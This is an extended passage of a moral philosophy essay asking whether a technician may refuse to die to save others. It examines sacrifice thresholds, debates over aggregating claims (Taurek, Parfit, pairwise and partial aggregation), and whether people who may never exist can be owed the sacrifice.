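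The most direct view is that the permission has no limit. This fits the common judgment that a person may save herself rather than two strangers, and the thought that no one is obliged to be tortured to death, however many people that would save. But it also allows the technician to save herself and let everyone else die, including her own family and friends.

Such a view also needs a standard for which losses are grave enough. Death as such can't be the standard, because a technician with a week to live would lose only a week, and hardly anyone thinks she may let a million people die for that. If the exemption instead covers anyone who would lose at least ten years, a technician with ten years left may refuse to save eight billion people, while a colleague with a month less may have to die for a thousand. Torture may be a better candidate for an exemption than death, but if the agony makes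 torture special, the exemption doesn't cover a technician whose death would be quick.

A multiplier that rises without bound avoids such a sudden jump. It has to become infinite at the loss of a whole life, since any finite value there would give a threshold. The formula in the previous section, on which saving *n* strangers could require her to give up *n*/(*n* + 10) of the good left in her life, has this feature. If she would lose a fraction *c* of that good, the multiplier is 10/(1 − *c*), which is about 10 for tiny losses, 20 for half, 100 for nine-tenths and 1,000 for 99 per cent. There is no finite multiplier for losing all of it, so she could not be required to die to save any number of strangers.

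With eight billion lives at stake, though, this formula would require her to give up all but about a second and a half of her forty years. Other formulas would give different figures, but if the multiplier is finite for every loss short of her whole remaining life, the part she may keep always shrinks towards nothing as the number of lives grows. It is very hard to believe that eight billion people can have a claim on all of her life except its last moment. A defender could reply that being dead is bad in a way that lost time doesn't measure. But then the special badness of death would be what justifies her refusal, and the view would give her an unlimited permission to save herself after all.

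The remaining way is to limit the combined weight of lives. Suppose the technician's life counts a thousand times as much as one stranger's, and the combined weight of the strangers' lives approaches that of hers as their number grows but never reaches it. Then she never has to die for them.

But the same limit applies when she has almost nothing to lose. Let the weight of *N* lives be 1,000 × *N*/(*N* + 1,000). A million lives then weigh about 999, and eight billion weigh just under 1,000. The difference is about 1, roughly the weight of a single stranger. Suppose one lever would save a million people and another would save everyone, but she would lose a finger reaching the second. If she need not give up a finger to save one stranger, she need not give it up to save the other 7,999 million people either. That result seems worse than the one the limit was meant to prevent.

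A more careful version would limit only what lives can *require*. Each extra stranger would still make it better for her to stay, but past some point would not add to her duty to do so. This resembles Horgan and Timmons's idea that some reasons can favour an act but cannot make it a duty. If the limit applied only when she stood to lose her life, she would still have to give up the finger. But such a limit would be hard to distinguish from an unlimited permission, and would let her leave everyone to die.

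All three proposals are more attractive when the technician is choosing between her own life and ten others than between her own life and everyone else's. Their defenders can reply that each of the eight billion would lose only one life, as she would, so nobody's loss would be larger than hers. The strength of that reply depends on whether different people's losses add up. If they do, a finite threshold is easier to accept than any of these alternatives.

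### Why there is a permission at all

Some philosophers think that the permission needs no deeper explanation. Kagan was impatient with this view in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), complaining that the intuitive appeal of supererogation had blinded David Heyd, one of its defenders, to the inadequacies of his own discussion. If there is a deeper explanation, we could also learn from it whether the permission ends when enough lives are at stake.

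Scheffler bases the permission on what he calls the independence of the personal point of view. People care about their own lives and projects because these are theirs, and out of proportion to their importance in the world as a whole. A consequentialist can take account of this by counting the loss of a person's projects as a harm to her and adding it to everyone else's harms. But that person must then do whatever has the best overall result, however she feels about it. Scheffler would instead free people, within limits, to act from their own point of view. He doesn't claim to have refuted the consequentialist, and he thinks both approaches are rational responses to the same fact about people.

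The technician still cares about her own life in a special way when a million people are in danger, so this explanation still applies. But it doesn't determine how large the permission should be, so it doesn't support an unlimited one. Scheffler admits that it would fit even an egoist version, on which people may always put themselves first. The limit has to come from somewhere else, presumably from the million other people, who each have a point of view too. The explanation would also leave open the size of a multiplier claimed for a whole species.

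Woollard's argument from people's ownership of their bodies stops applying when enough lives are at stake, since it only counts against having to give way for slightly greater benefits. The same is true of a related argument about moral autonomy. Michael Slote and Seana Shiffrin argue that it is good for people to have a wide range of permissible options, which they would lose if they always had to do what was best. A duty to die that arose only when a million lives were at stake would leave nearly everyone's options as they are. The technician would lose all of hers, but if she left, a million people would lose all of theirs, so an argument from the value of having options can hardly favour her.

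Kamm and Seth Lazar both argue that people are ends in themselves and not mere means to good results. At least as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, this argument supports only *some* permission to do less than the best. It doesn't determine whether that permission extends to letting ten strangers die or a thousand. To rule out a threshold above which the permission ends, Kamm and Lazar would need the stronger claim that someone who is an end in herself can't owe her life to others, however many there are. But the others are ends in themselves too, so Kamm and Lazar would also need to show that the others' status can't add up to outweigh hers.

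Garrett Cullity tried to show that a morality without such permissions contradicts itself. If it is wrong for me to spend $1,000 on my own pleasures, he argued, it must also be wrong for the people I help to spend it on theirs. But I can't have a duty to help others do what would be wrong for me. So they must be permitted to spend some of it on themselves, and then I must be too. Richard Arneson replied that a pleasure can be good for someone even if it was wrong for her to pursue it, and that $1,000 does more good for a poor person than for a rich one.

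Arneson's reply seems right, and Cullity's argument would not help the technician much anyway. People who owe their lives to her may be free to enjoy them in ordinary ways, but it doesn't follow that they would be free to let a million others die. Their freedom therefore can't show that she is free to let a million people die.

None of these arguments gives a good reason to think the permission is unlimited. The arguments from autonomy and from the ownership of one's body suggest that it is limited. The arguments made by Scheffler, Kamm and Lazar leave open how large it is.

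### Whether a threshold is arbitrary

A critic may find any threshold absurd, because if the technician may leave a thousand people to die, adding one more person can't make it wrong.

Part of the answer is that there need not be an exact number of lives at which she becomes obliged to stay. We know that a man with no hair is bald and that a man with a full head of hair isn't, even though no single hair makes the difference. Similarly, it could be clear that she may leave two strangers and must stay for everyone, but unclear what she must do for five thousand.

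Even if there were an exact number, a choice that just passed it might be only slightly wrong, because impermissible acts differ in how wrong they are. Wessels points out that pinching one's brother for no reason and killing a hundred people for no reason are both impermissible, though the killing is far worse. "Impermissible" is like "rich", which applies to both an ordinary millionaire and Bill Gates. If the threshold were 1,001, leaving 1,001 people to die might be only slightly wrong, since she would be permitted to leave 1,000, while leaving a million would be much worse.

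People who reject thresholds also have to draw lines. An unlimited permission needs a line between losses that are grave enough and those that aren't, and another between certain death and mere risk. A consequentialist can avoid these lines by counting everyone equally, so that two lives always outweigh one. But then the technician must die to save two strangers, and most people would rather accept a blurred line than that conclusion.

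A harder version of the objection is that, even if the line is blurred, we need a reason why it falls around a thousand rather than around ten or a million. The arguments for the permission don't provide one. We have only our judgments about cases, which are fairly firm for two strangers and for a million, but not for the wide range of numbers in between.

This is a weakness in any claim about where the threshold is, but a much smaller one in the claim that a threshold exists. People who put M anywhere between ten and a million can disagree by a factor of 100,000, but they all have to agree that the technician must stay if everyone else's life is at stake. To deny that, someone would need a multiplier in the billions for the loss of a life, or no multiplier at all.

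### Sacrifices over a lifetime

The technician faces one emergency, but someone who gives to charity faces a long series of them, and multipliers don't handle a series well. Suppose that M is ten and that each gift of $1,000 does twenty times as much good for the recipient as it costs the giver. She must then make each gift in turn. Applying the multiplier to the whole series doesn't help, because a hundred such gifts still do twenty times as much good as they cost her. She may end up with very little, even though each gift was a small sacrifice.

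One response is to cap the total that morality can demand over a lifetime. But someone who had reached the cap could then refuse to spend even $1 to save a drowning child. Scheffler rejected a similar arrangement, in which people would have to do the most good they could half the time and could do whatever they liked the other half. He objected that this would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist who was free to do anything at all.

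Pummer's proposal is better. He holds that people's permission not to help further grows stronger with the sacrifices they make by helping, including those they will make later in life. If the donor's multiplier had doubled by the time she had given away half of what she owned, she could stop there, because each further gift would do at most twenty times as much good as she lost by giving it. She would still have to spend $1 to save a child, since even a much stronger permission can't justify letting someone die to keep $1. By the same reasoning, someone who kept coming across children drowning in ponds could eventually stop rescuing them.

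The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who has spent years wrongly favouring himself may have a weaker permission than other people to put himself first. He might have to help a stranger who would gain nine times what he would lose, when someone with a better record could refuse. But however selfish he has been, he shouldn't have to die to save two people.

A record of past sacrifice would matter for the technician only near the threshold. Suppose she lost a leg containing an earlier leak, and this raised her multiplier from 1,000 to 2,000. She would then be allowed to leave 1,500 strangers to die, while a colleague who had never made a sacrifice would have to stay, but neither would be allowed to leave a million.

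Repeated risk is more complicated. Suppose that M is 100 for the loss of a life and that a rescuer can save one stranger at a time by taking a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. She loses a thousandth of a life on average with each rescue, so she must take the risk. But if she takes it about 700 times, she is as likely as not to die. Under a fixed multiplier, she still has no reason to stop, since rescuers in her position would save about a thousand people on average for every rescuer who died.

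Pummer's approach could let the rescuer stop, but only if dangers she has survived count as sacrifices. If only injuries counted, someone who had come through 500 rescues unhurt would have to keep going as if she had just started, while someone badly hurt on her first rescue could stop. That seems unfair to the first rescuer, who has risked her life 500 times, so those risks should count for something.

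## Whether many people's claims can be added together

A rescuer's repeated risks add up because they all fall on her. It is less obvious that the deaths she prevents add up, because they would fall on different people. The threshold argument depends on adding up people's claims, where a claim is what a person can ask of someone else because of what he stands to lose. According to the argument, one stranger's claim to be saved is too weak to require the technician's life, but a million such claims together are strong enough. Philosophers call this aggregation, and some think it is a mistake.

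### Taurek's coin

The best-known attack on aggregation is Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Taurek imagines owning a drug that six people need to survive. One, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an equal chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty others.

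Taurek's reason is that every loss is a loss to somebody. David would lose his life, and so would each of the five, but nobody would lose five lives. Similarly, many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. Taurek thinks that people who decide by counting lives treat human beings like valuable objects. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save the five in one room rather than the one in another, because five are worth more to him. But he cares about people's losses because of what those losses mean to them.

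Taurek then supposes the drug belongs to David. The five strangers ask David to give it up, since it would be worse for five people to die than for one. David can ask, "Worse for whom?" For each of the six, the worse outcome is the one in which they die. Taurek thinks David may keep the drug. None of the five has a claim on it, he says, so the five together have none. The technician could say the same to the strangers in the corridor, however many there were.

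Taurek argues from what David may do to what others may do. If David may save himself rather than the five, then another owner of the drug may also save David, unless she has some special obligation to the others. He concludes that nobody has a general duty to save the greater number. Taurek applies the same reasoning to unequal losses. If a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, an onlooker may also save the man's arm and let the stranger die.

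Taurek did allow numbers to matter when people had agreed that they should. Suppose islanders buy a rescue ship without knowing where they will be when the volcano erupts. They would all agree to send it wherever most people were, because that gives each of them the best chance of survival, and the captain would then have to follow the agreement. A city could similarly agree that whoever is able to contain a leak must do so, even if it kills her. But the technician works beside the pathogen, so she is much more likely than others to be the one who dies. She is like Taurek's islanders who live at the thinly populated end of the island and know the ship will usually go to the other end. They might refuse to join or ask to pay less. An agreement she would have had good reason to refuse can't bind her the way an oath binds a soldier.

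### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answered that David has an agent-relative permission to save *himself*, meaning one that depends on who is choosing. A man may perhaps save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but an onlooker who would lose nothing either way ought to save the life. Likewise, David's freedom to keep his own drug does not show that a stranger with a drug may let five people die.

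This seems to defeat Taurek's argument about onlookers, but it doesn't affect David's own permission. Parfit accepts that people may decline to save five others if doing so would be too great a sacrifice. The technician can therefore agree with everything he says about agent-relative permissions and still leave without saving two strangers. She needs to know whether that permission would still hold if a million lives were at stake.

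Parfit also defended the idea that different people's suffering can be added together. Someone might decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, because she would suffer more altogether. The comparison makes sense even though she would never feel all fifty at once. If fifty people had one such headache each, there would be about as much suffering in total. C. S. Lewis had argued that there is no such total because nobody feels it. Parfit replied that one might as well say that one person's pains at different times don't add up.

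Parfit answered the question "Worse for whom?" by pointing out that if no outcome could be worse than another, and badness were our only reason to prevent outcomes, we would have no reason to prevent even those that were worse for everyone. David can admit that five deaths are worse than one and still prefer to live without being a bad person, because the better outcome would require too much of him. Parfit also denied that saving the larger number treats people unequally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

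The slogan doesn't settle the matter by itself, since Taurek also treats people equally by giving them equal chances. It is harder for him to answer a case in Sanders (1988), *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, where we can save either one person or a planet of ten billion. Taurek would have to toss a coin here too. Sanders grants that losses *to* people don't sum, but argues that the loss *of* people also matters, so numbers are always relevant. Taurek would say this treats people as objects. But it is much clearer that tossing a coin for ten billion lives is wrong than that any of the premises supporting the toss is true.

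Cohen (2014) argues in *Don't Count on Taurek* that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. To illustrate, suppose a rescuer can save either Ann alone or both Beth and Carl, and she sets out for Beth and Carl. If numbers don't count, she may switch to Ann. If she then learns that she can still reach Beth but no longer Carl, she may switch again. She ends up saving only Beth, and Carl dies for nobody's benefit, although neither switch was wrong. Taurek admitted in a footnote that overlapping groups complicated his view, and he set them aside.

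In the journal's letters pages, Charles Fried, a legal philosopher who sided with Taurek, considered a man who could save either one stranger or five, but only by a heroic sacrifice. Fried argued that since no one could criticise the man for saving nobody, no one could criticise him for saving the one instead of the five. Parfit (1979), in *Correspondence*, replied that he might be able to save either Fried's life or Fried's umbrella, and that either might require a heroic sacrifice. Parfit would be free to save neither, but he would deserve criticism for choosing the umbrella.

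Parfit's reply supports the earlier verdict that a technician who has decided to stay must also close the valve that would save a second group. It also shows that someone who rejects thresholds need not accept much of Taurek's view. They can agree that eight billion deaths are far worse than one and that the technician must save as many people as she can if she stays. They only have to deny that any number of lives could require her to stay.

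### Comparing claims one at a time

Parfit himself suggested how they might do this, writing that the urgency of people's moral claims doesn't always match how bad the outcomes are. A million deaths may be much worse than one, but duties depend on what each person can ask for on his own behalf.

Pairwise comparison sets each person's claim against each other person's, one at a time, and the strongest claim prevails. Thomas Nagel discussed the idea in the 1970s. T. M. Scanlon made a similar idea central to his moral theory, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can reject a principle, each for their own reasons, and they can't pool their complaints. The appeal of this approach is clearest when the claims are very unequal. If a man will die unless a million people each put up with a headache, none of them could tell him that her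 headache matters more than his life.

Applied to the technician, pairwise comparison gives an argument against any threshold:

1. She may save herself rather than one stranger who would lose as much as she would.
2. Whether she must stay depends on comparing what she would lose with each stranger's claim, one at a time.
3. Putting a second stranger in danger doesn't make the first stranger's claim any stronger.
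4. So with two strangers in the corridor, she faces two separate claims, and her permission defeats each of them.
5. The same is true of any number of strangers, so no number can require her to die.

Each stranger's claim has a weight of 1, and the technician's own life has a weight of M, the multiplier. If claims are compared one at a time, she must stay only if any one stranger's claim is greater than M. Each claim is still 1 whether there are two strangers or eight billion, so even if M were as low as two, no number of strangers would oblige her to stay. This argument therefore doesn't require an infinite multiplier.

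Scanlon tried to account for numbers by using them to break ties. When an onlooker has the drug, David's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and the other four break the tie. But the technician's case doesn't begin with a tie. If her permission defeats the first stranger's claim, it also defeats the second's, so there is no tie to break. If the first stranger's claim balances hers, the second stranger breaks the tie, and she must die to save two people. A threshold in the thousands would require many claims to outweigh her permission together, which is again aggregation.

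The obvious objection is that pairwise comparison lets her refuse even when everyone else's life is at stake. A defender might say that a sole survivor would have little to live for, so suppose that her family, her friends and a thousand other people are safe in a shelter and will have decent lives there with her. Pairwise comparison still permits her to let the remaining eight billion people die.

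It also lets her refuse much smaller sacrifices, because the most she can owe to everyone is the most she can owe to any one of them. On the earlier figures, with M at 10 and forty good years at stake for each person, she had to give up just under four years to save one stranger. If claims never add up, she has to give up no more than that to save eight billion, so she could refuse a five-year prison sentence that would save them all. Taurek did not think that anyone should give up an arm to save his life. If he was right and numbers don't count, nobody has to give up an arm to save humanity, at least if nobody else would lose more than Taurek would. That is harder to accept than an unlimited permission to save one's own life, which applies only to the gravest losses.

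A defender of pairwise comparison could point out that some of the eight billion would lose more than the technician, such as a baby with eighty years ahead of her or someone who would die in agony. Pairwise comparison can take account of that. But if M is 10, the technician would have to sacrifice herself only if someone's loss would be more than ten times as bad as her own. It would also be strange if her duty to save humanity depended on whether one such person existed.

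Pairwise comparison has another problem, which doesn't depend on large numbers. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) compares arrangements A and B below, which distribute the same amounts of welfare differently among three people. An impartial observer would naturally think them equally good. C is a third arrangement of the same amounts.

| Arrangement | Tom | Dick | Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
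| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Choosing A over B would make Tom two units worse off, while choosing B over A would make Dick and Harriet only one unit worse off each. Since Tom has the strongest single claim, B beats A. In the same way, C beats B because Dick has the strongest claim, and A beats C because Harriet does. So whichever arrangement we choose, another beats it in a pairwise comparison.

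### Letting only strong enough claims add up

According to *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014), many people believe that we ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. They also believe that we ought to save one person from death rather than save any number of people from a very minor harm. Neither simple addition nor pairwise comparison can explain both beliefs, because pairwise comparison conflicts with the first and simple addition conflicts with the second.

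Partial aggregation allows some claims to be added together but not others. Frances Kamm outlined the view, and Voorhoeve developed it into a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. Under this principle, a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We then add up the claims that count on each side and satisfy those on the side with the larger total.

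For example, suppose a death weighs 1,000, a lost leg 100 and a headache 1, and a claim counts only if it is at least a twentieth as strong as the strongest opposing claim. A lost leg then counts against a death, so an onlooker should save eleven people's legs rather than one person's life. But a headache doesn't count against a death, so the onlooker should save the life even if a billion people will have headaches as a result.

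The cut-off of a twentieth is arbitrary, and *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2017) proposes a better test. A claim counts if we could sympathise with a person who wanted to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Most of us can sympathise with someone who would rather keep the use of her legs than save a stranger's life, but we can't sympathise with someone who would let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

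Each stranger in the technician's case would lose his life, and anyone can sympathise with his wanting to live even if she must die. So every stranger's claim counts, and the claims add up until, at some number of strangers, she is required to die. She would never be required to die to prevent headaches, however many, because we can't sympathise with people who would put their headaches ahead of her life.

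If claims simply add up, enough headaches could require her to die. Suppose that an hour's headache is as bad as losing an hour of life and that she has forty years left, which is about 350,000 hours. Even with M at 1,000, she would have to die to spare a little over 350 million people an hour's headache each. People who find this absurd don't have to reject aggregation altogether, because partial aggregation lets them reject it for headaches and keep it for lives.

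The priority the technician may give her own life doesn't make the strangers' claims too weak to count under partial aggregation. Someone who denies that there is a threshold might argue that it does, because if M is 1,000, each stranger's life weighs only a thousandth as much as hers, just as a headache weighs a thousandth as much as a death in the made-up example. But this confuses what people stand to lose with how much priority she may give herself. Voorhoeve's test depends on whether we can sympathise with the *stranger*, who would lose as much as she would. Van Gils, in a thesis on partial aggregation, discusses Schönherr's objection that the test begs the question. That could be a serious problem when the claims are very unequal, since people may disagree about whose wishes deserve sympathy, but it is hardly a problem when someone wants to stay alive.

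Horton (2021) raises a more serious objection to partial aggregation in a review of such views. They can rank options in a circle, and they can let an option that nobody would take affect the choice between the others. Suppose a rescuer can save one person's life, twenty people's legs or a thousand people's fingers, with the weights given above. Saving the legs takes priority over saving the life, by 2,000 to 1,000. Saving the fingers takes priority over saving the legs, by 10,000 to 2,000. But saving the life takes priority over saving the fingers, because a broken finger is too minor to count against a death.

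If the rescuer can choose among all three, she might compare every claim with the strongest one, the dying person's. The fingers then don't count, and she should save the legs. If the dying person drifts out of reach, she should save the fingers instead, because a broken finger does count against a lost leg. But she was never going to save the dying person, so it is hard to see why losing that option should change whom she helps.

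This is a good objection to partial aggregation as a general theory, but it has little bearing on the technician's case. When every stranger would lose a life as good as hers, all their claims count and no circle arises. Someone persuaded by the objection can switch to simple addition, which avoids the circle and still gives a threshold. Pairwise comparison would be no improvement, because it produces a circle in the case of Tom, Dick and Harriet.

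### What someone who denies a threshold must accept

One way to deny a threshold is to say that different people's claims can never be added together. Then an onlooker has no duty to save ten billion people rather than one, and a person who need not give up an arm to save one stranger need not give it up to save everyone. Letting numbers break ties would correct the first result but not the second.

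Another view is that claims add up when an onlooker is choosing between strangers, but not when the agent's own life is at stake. This is more believable, because it requires the onlooker to save the ten billion, but it needs an explanation of why the claims stop adding up. If an onlooker has the drug, the five strangers' claims together outweigh David's. If David has it, he may give his own life extra weight, but their claims are as strong as before, so his life would need unlimited weight to outweigh any number of such claims. This view therefore needs the unlimited permission too, and has the same problem of deciding which losses are grave enough.

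In both versions, a technician who could save eight billion people does nothing wrong by walking out. A defender of either version can say that this would be the worst outcome in history and that a better person would have stayed. But they must also say that if one stranger is already in danger, putting everyone else in danger adds nothing to her duty to stay, or never adds enough to require her to stay. Anyone who finds that harder to believe than the claim that losses add up has good reason to accept a threshold, even if they can't say where it is.

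## Whether people who might never exist can be owed a sacrifice

So far, everyone the technician could save has already been alive. The largest numbers in arguments about sacrifice include people not yet born, many of whom will never exist unless someone makes the sacrifice. A pathogen that could kill everyone threatens both the living and the unborn. To consider the unborn separately, suppose instead that it kills nobody but makes everyone on Earth permanently infertile. Humanity will then continue only if the technician seals herself in and dies.

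Those people would lose something themselves, such as the children they had hoped for. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) discusses a similar case from which Jonathan Glover removed this complication. Everyone takes a drug that makes them infertile but also so happy that they are better off overall. Glover still thought it would be wrong to let humanity end this way. Suppose the pathogen also left everyone better off overall. If the technician were still obliged to die to stop it, the reason would have to involve people who don't yet exist.

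### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of the world's population and one that kills everyone. According to the online entry *Derek Parfit*, he thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the smaller war than between the two wars. If only deaths count, they are right, because with eight billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills another 80 million.

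Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. The survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, but the larger war would prevent nearly all the history humans might have had. Utilitarians could agree with him because of the lost happiness. People who care more about science, art and moral progress could agree because most of what humans might achieve would be lost too.

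This argument is about how bad the outcomes are. It doesn't settle whether anyone is obliged to die to prevent the worse one. The utilitarian version counts lives that never begin as losses.

### Saving a life and creating one

If the infertility spreads, a woman who would have been born in fifty years loses nothing, unlike a stranger left to die, because she never exists. Frick retells an old Yiddish joke that depends on this. One man says life is so terrible that it would be better never to have been born, and the other replies that hardly anyone is so lucky.

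Being created can still be good for someone. Jeff McMahan, whom Frick follows here, calls it an existential benefit when the good in the person's life outweighs the bad. He contrasts this with ordinary benefits, which go to people who exist anyway. A person can receive an existential benefit even though she would not have been worse off without it.

Most people think there is a strong moral reason not to have a child whose life would be nothing but suffering, but no moral reason to have a child just because the child would be happy. This pair of judgments is called the procreation asymmetry, which Jan Narveson first discussed in 1967. People also think it is about as bad to create a miserable life as to make an existing life miserable, but they see far less reason to create a happy life than to make an existing one happy, so the asymmetry isn't just an instance of harms mattering more than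 benefits.

The obvious objection to the asymmetry is that if a child's future misery counts against having her, her future happiness should count in favour. But the asymmetry is hard to give up. Frick quotes the philosopher John Broome, who argued against it for almost fifteen years and still found it attractive. Broome also noticed that when people judge the value of safer roads, they count the lives saved but ignore the descendants the survivors will have.

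### The non-identity problem

One response to the asymmetry is to ignore anyone whose existence depends on what we do. The non-identity problem makes this difficult. In a case called Depletion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* takes from Parfit, a community chooses between conserving resources and using them up. Using them up would make living people slightly better off, but people in two hundred years would have lives worth 40 on some scale instead of 80. A life worth 40 is still well worth living.

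The choice also affects who is born. People would take different jobs, live in different places and meet different partners under one policy than under the other. Even couples who would meet under both policies would conceive at different times, from a different egg and sperm, and so have different children. After two hundred years, there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the other policy.

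If the community uses up the resources, nobody in the future is worse off than he would otherwise have been. Someone with a life worth 40 can't complain that he could have had 80, because he would never have existed if the community had conserved the resources. Nearly everyone still thinks the community did wrong. Parfit thought its choice was just as wrong as if it had made people worse off who would have existed either way, and he called this the No-Difference View.

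Climate change is another such case. In *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem*, McMahan thinks no sane person doubts that there are moral reasons not to cause the droughts and floods that emissions will bring. If only harm to particular people mattered, much of this damage would be no reason to cut emissions. So there must be some reasons to care about the future that don't depend on anyone being worse off. It is less clear that these include reasons to ensure that people exist at all.

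### The total view

On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, and creating a happy life adds to that total just as extending an existing one does. Combined with standard consequentialism, this view requires the technician to die if her death would lead to two extra lives as good as the rest of hers. Combined with a multiplier of 1,000, it requires her to die for 1,001 such lives. She can therefore have a duty to sacrifice herself so that a fairly small number of new people will exist.

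This is hard to believe in small cases. Suppose a laboratory fault will destroy two thousand frozen donor eggs, each of which would have become a happy child, and that the would-be parents will be just as content without them. Hardly anyone thinks a technician must die to save the eggs.

The total view also changes ordinary rescues, as Broome's remark about roads suggests. Suppose that M is 10 and that each survivor adds, on average, one person to each of the next thirty generations, with every life as good as the one the technician would lose. Two strangers and their descendants count for 62 lives. The technician and her descendants count for 40, 10 for her own life and 30 for theirs, so she must die for two strangers. If descendants didn't count, she would have to die only for eleven or more. If M is 1,000, counting descendants lowers the threshold from 1,001 to 34. A defender of the total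 view could reply that other families would have more children in a less crowded world, so saving someone adds fewer people. But it would be strange if her duty to two strangers depended on population forecasts.

Suppose there are ten billion people whose lives are each worth 100, and we add ten billion others, in a place nobody else can reach, with lives worth 40. Parfit found it hard to believe that the extra people make things worse. If we then bring everyone to 80, the worse-off gain 40 each and the better-off lose only 20, which looks like an improvement. If adding the extra people was an improvement too, twenty billion people at 80 are better than ten billion at 100. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which by this reasoning is the best outcome of all. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view implies it directly,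 and so implies that the technician could be obliged to give her life to bring about enough lives that were barely worth living.

### Person-affecting views

On a strong person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. The infertility harms nobody, so the people who would have been born give the technician no reason to stay, however many there would have been.

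But some future people will exist whatever we do. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit described another technician, who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later it leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands. Parfit assumed that the same people would have been born whether or not the man checked the tank, so the leak makes them worse off. On a strong person-affecting view, they can therefore count just as the strangers in the corridor do, and if enough of them were in danger, someone could be obliged to die to make the tank safe.

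It would be odd, however, if this depended on the same people existing either way. Checking a gauge may change nobody's life, but a death at the site would lead to a funeral and an inquiry, and the technician's widower might remarry. Over two centuries, the effects might spread until they changed who was born almost everywhere. On the strong view, the technician's death would have helped none of the people it was meant to save, even though it prevented thousands of deaths. This is the non-identity problem again, and a good reason to reject the strong view.

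Another version counts everyone who ever actually lives. Frick objects that this makes duties depend on what people choose. If the technician stays, the future generations will actually live, so it was important to do what was good for them. If she leaves, they never exist and she has neglected nobody. This version can't help her decide, because she might have a duty to stay only if she stays.

Weak person-affecting views give extra importance to benefits for people who will exist anyway, but allow that an outcome can be better in other ways. They can therefore condemn Depletion. If they also give new happy lives some weight, a large enough unborn population can still make the sacrifice a duty. Suppose that a new life counts a thousandth as much as a stranger's and that M is 1,000. The technician must then die for slightly more than a million new people, and estimates of how many people could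 live in the future are vastly higher. To avoid this, a weak view must limit how much sacrifice new lives can require, however many there are, or give them no weight in deciding what is required.

Parfit eventually adopted a different kind of person-affecting view. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), he counted the benefits of being brought into existence and gave large benefits to individuals more weight than tiny benefits spread over a vast population. This weighting helps him resist the Repugnant Conclusion, but it doesn't help the technician, because the people born after her could have very good lives.

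### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick tries to keep the asymmetry and still condemn Depletion. He thinks the total view treats people as containers for welfare, when welfare matters only because people do. His argument against a duty to create happy people goes roughly like this:

1. A person's welfare matters only because the person matters.
2. A person matters because of what she is like, for instance because things can go well or badly for her.
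3. Someone who never exists isn't like anything.
4. So it is of no moral concern that someone who never exists misses out on happiness.
5. So there is no moral reason to create a person just because she would be happy.

Frick thinks our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existence. He compares them to a climber's reason to have an oxygen mask. If she has no working mask, she has a reason not to climb Everest, but having one gives her no reason to climb it. Similarly, he thinks we have a reason to make sure that *if* we create someone, her life is worth living. If her life would be miserable whatever we did, the only way to do this is not to create her. If it would be happy, we can either create her or create nobody.

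Frick deals with Depletion by adding that if we are going to create someone, we have a reason to create the person whose life would go better. Whoever comes to exist, we will have reason to want her life to go as well as possible. The community should therefore conserve its resources, but it has no such reason to make sure that there is a next generation.

*Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Bykvist and Campbell 2025) criticises Frick's account but considers it more plausible than earlier ones. The blog post *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that he confuses two distinctions when he contrasts caring about people with promoting good states of affairs. His argument does seem to have a gap here, since parents can love a child for her own sake and also think it good that there is such a child to love. Frick also compares creating people to making promises, since being able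 to keep a promise is no reason to make one. Aaron (2022) rejects such analogies. Keeping a promise may only avoid a wrong, while a happy life contains things that are good in themselves. But the asymmetry doesn't depend on Frick's defence, and Aaron later offered another explanation of it in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (2023).

If Frick is right, the happiness of people who would otherwise never exist can't make the technician's sacrifice a duty, but preventing miserable lives could. Suppose that, if she left, a million people would be born who would do nothing but suffer. Frick's account gives her a strong reason to prevent this, and with enough such people that reason could be strong enough to require her death. Future people's welfare could also count if people were going to exist either way and the pathogen would make their lives much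 worse.

Frick still thinks humanity's survival matters, because humanity is valuable for its own sake. James Lenman had argued that if having more white rhinos at one time is no better, it is hard to see why having more of them over time would be. Frick replies that people who cherish a culture want it to last and needn't want it to have as many members as possible. In his view, each generation has a moral reason to keep humanity going, though other considerations can outweigh that reason.

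This gives the technician a reason to stop the infertility, but the reason doesn't grow with the size of future generations. If it required her to die, it would do so whether a hundred million people or ten billion lived in each century. Hardly anyone thinks a person must die to save a language. Humanity is worth far more than one language, so the comparison doesn't settle whether she must die, but it shows that something can be irreplaceable without anyone being obliged to die for it.

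### Whether only a claim can demand a life

If the technician walks out, a stranger who dies in the corridor as a result could complain that she let him die. So could someone killed by leaking waste two centuries later, if he was going to exist anyway. A person born to a life of agony because she left could also complain. But if her leaving causes only infertility, nobody could complain, because no one who ever lives is worse off than if she had stayed. If she should have stayed in that case, it is for the impersonal reason that the world would have been better, not because she owed it to anyone.

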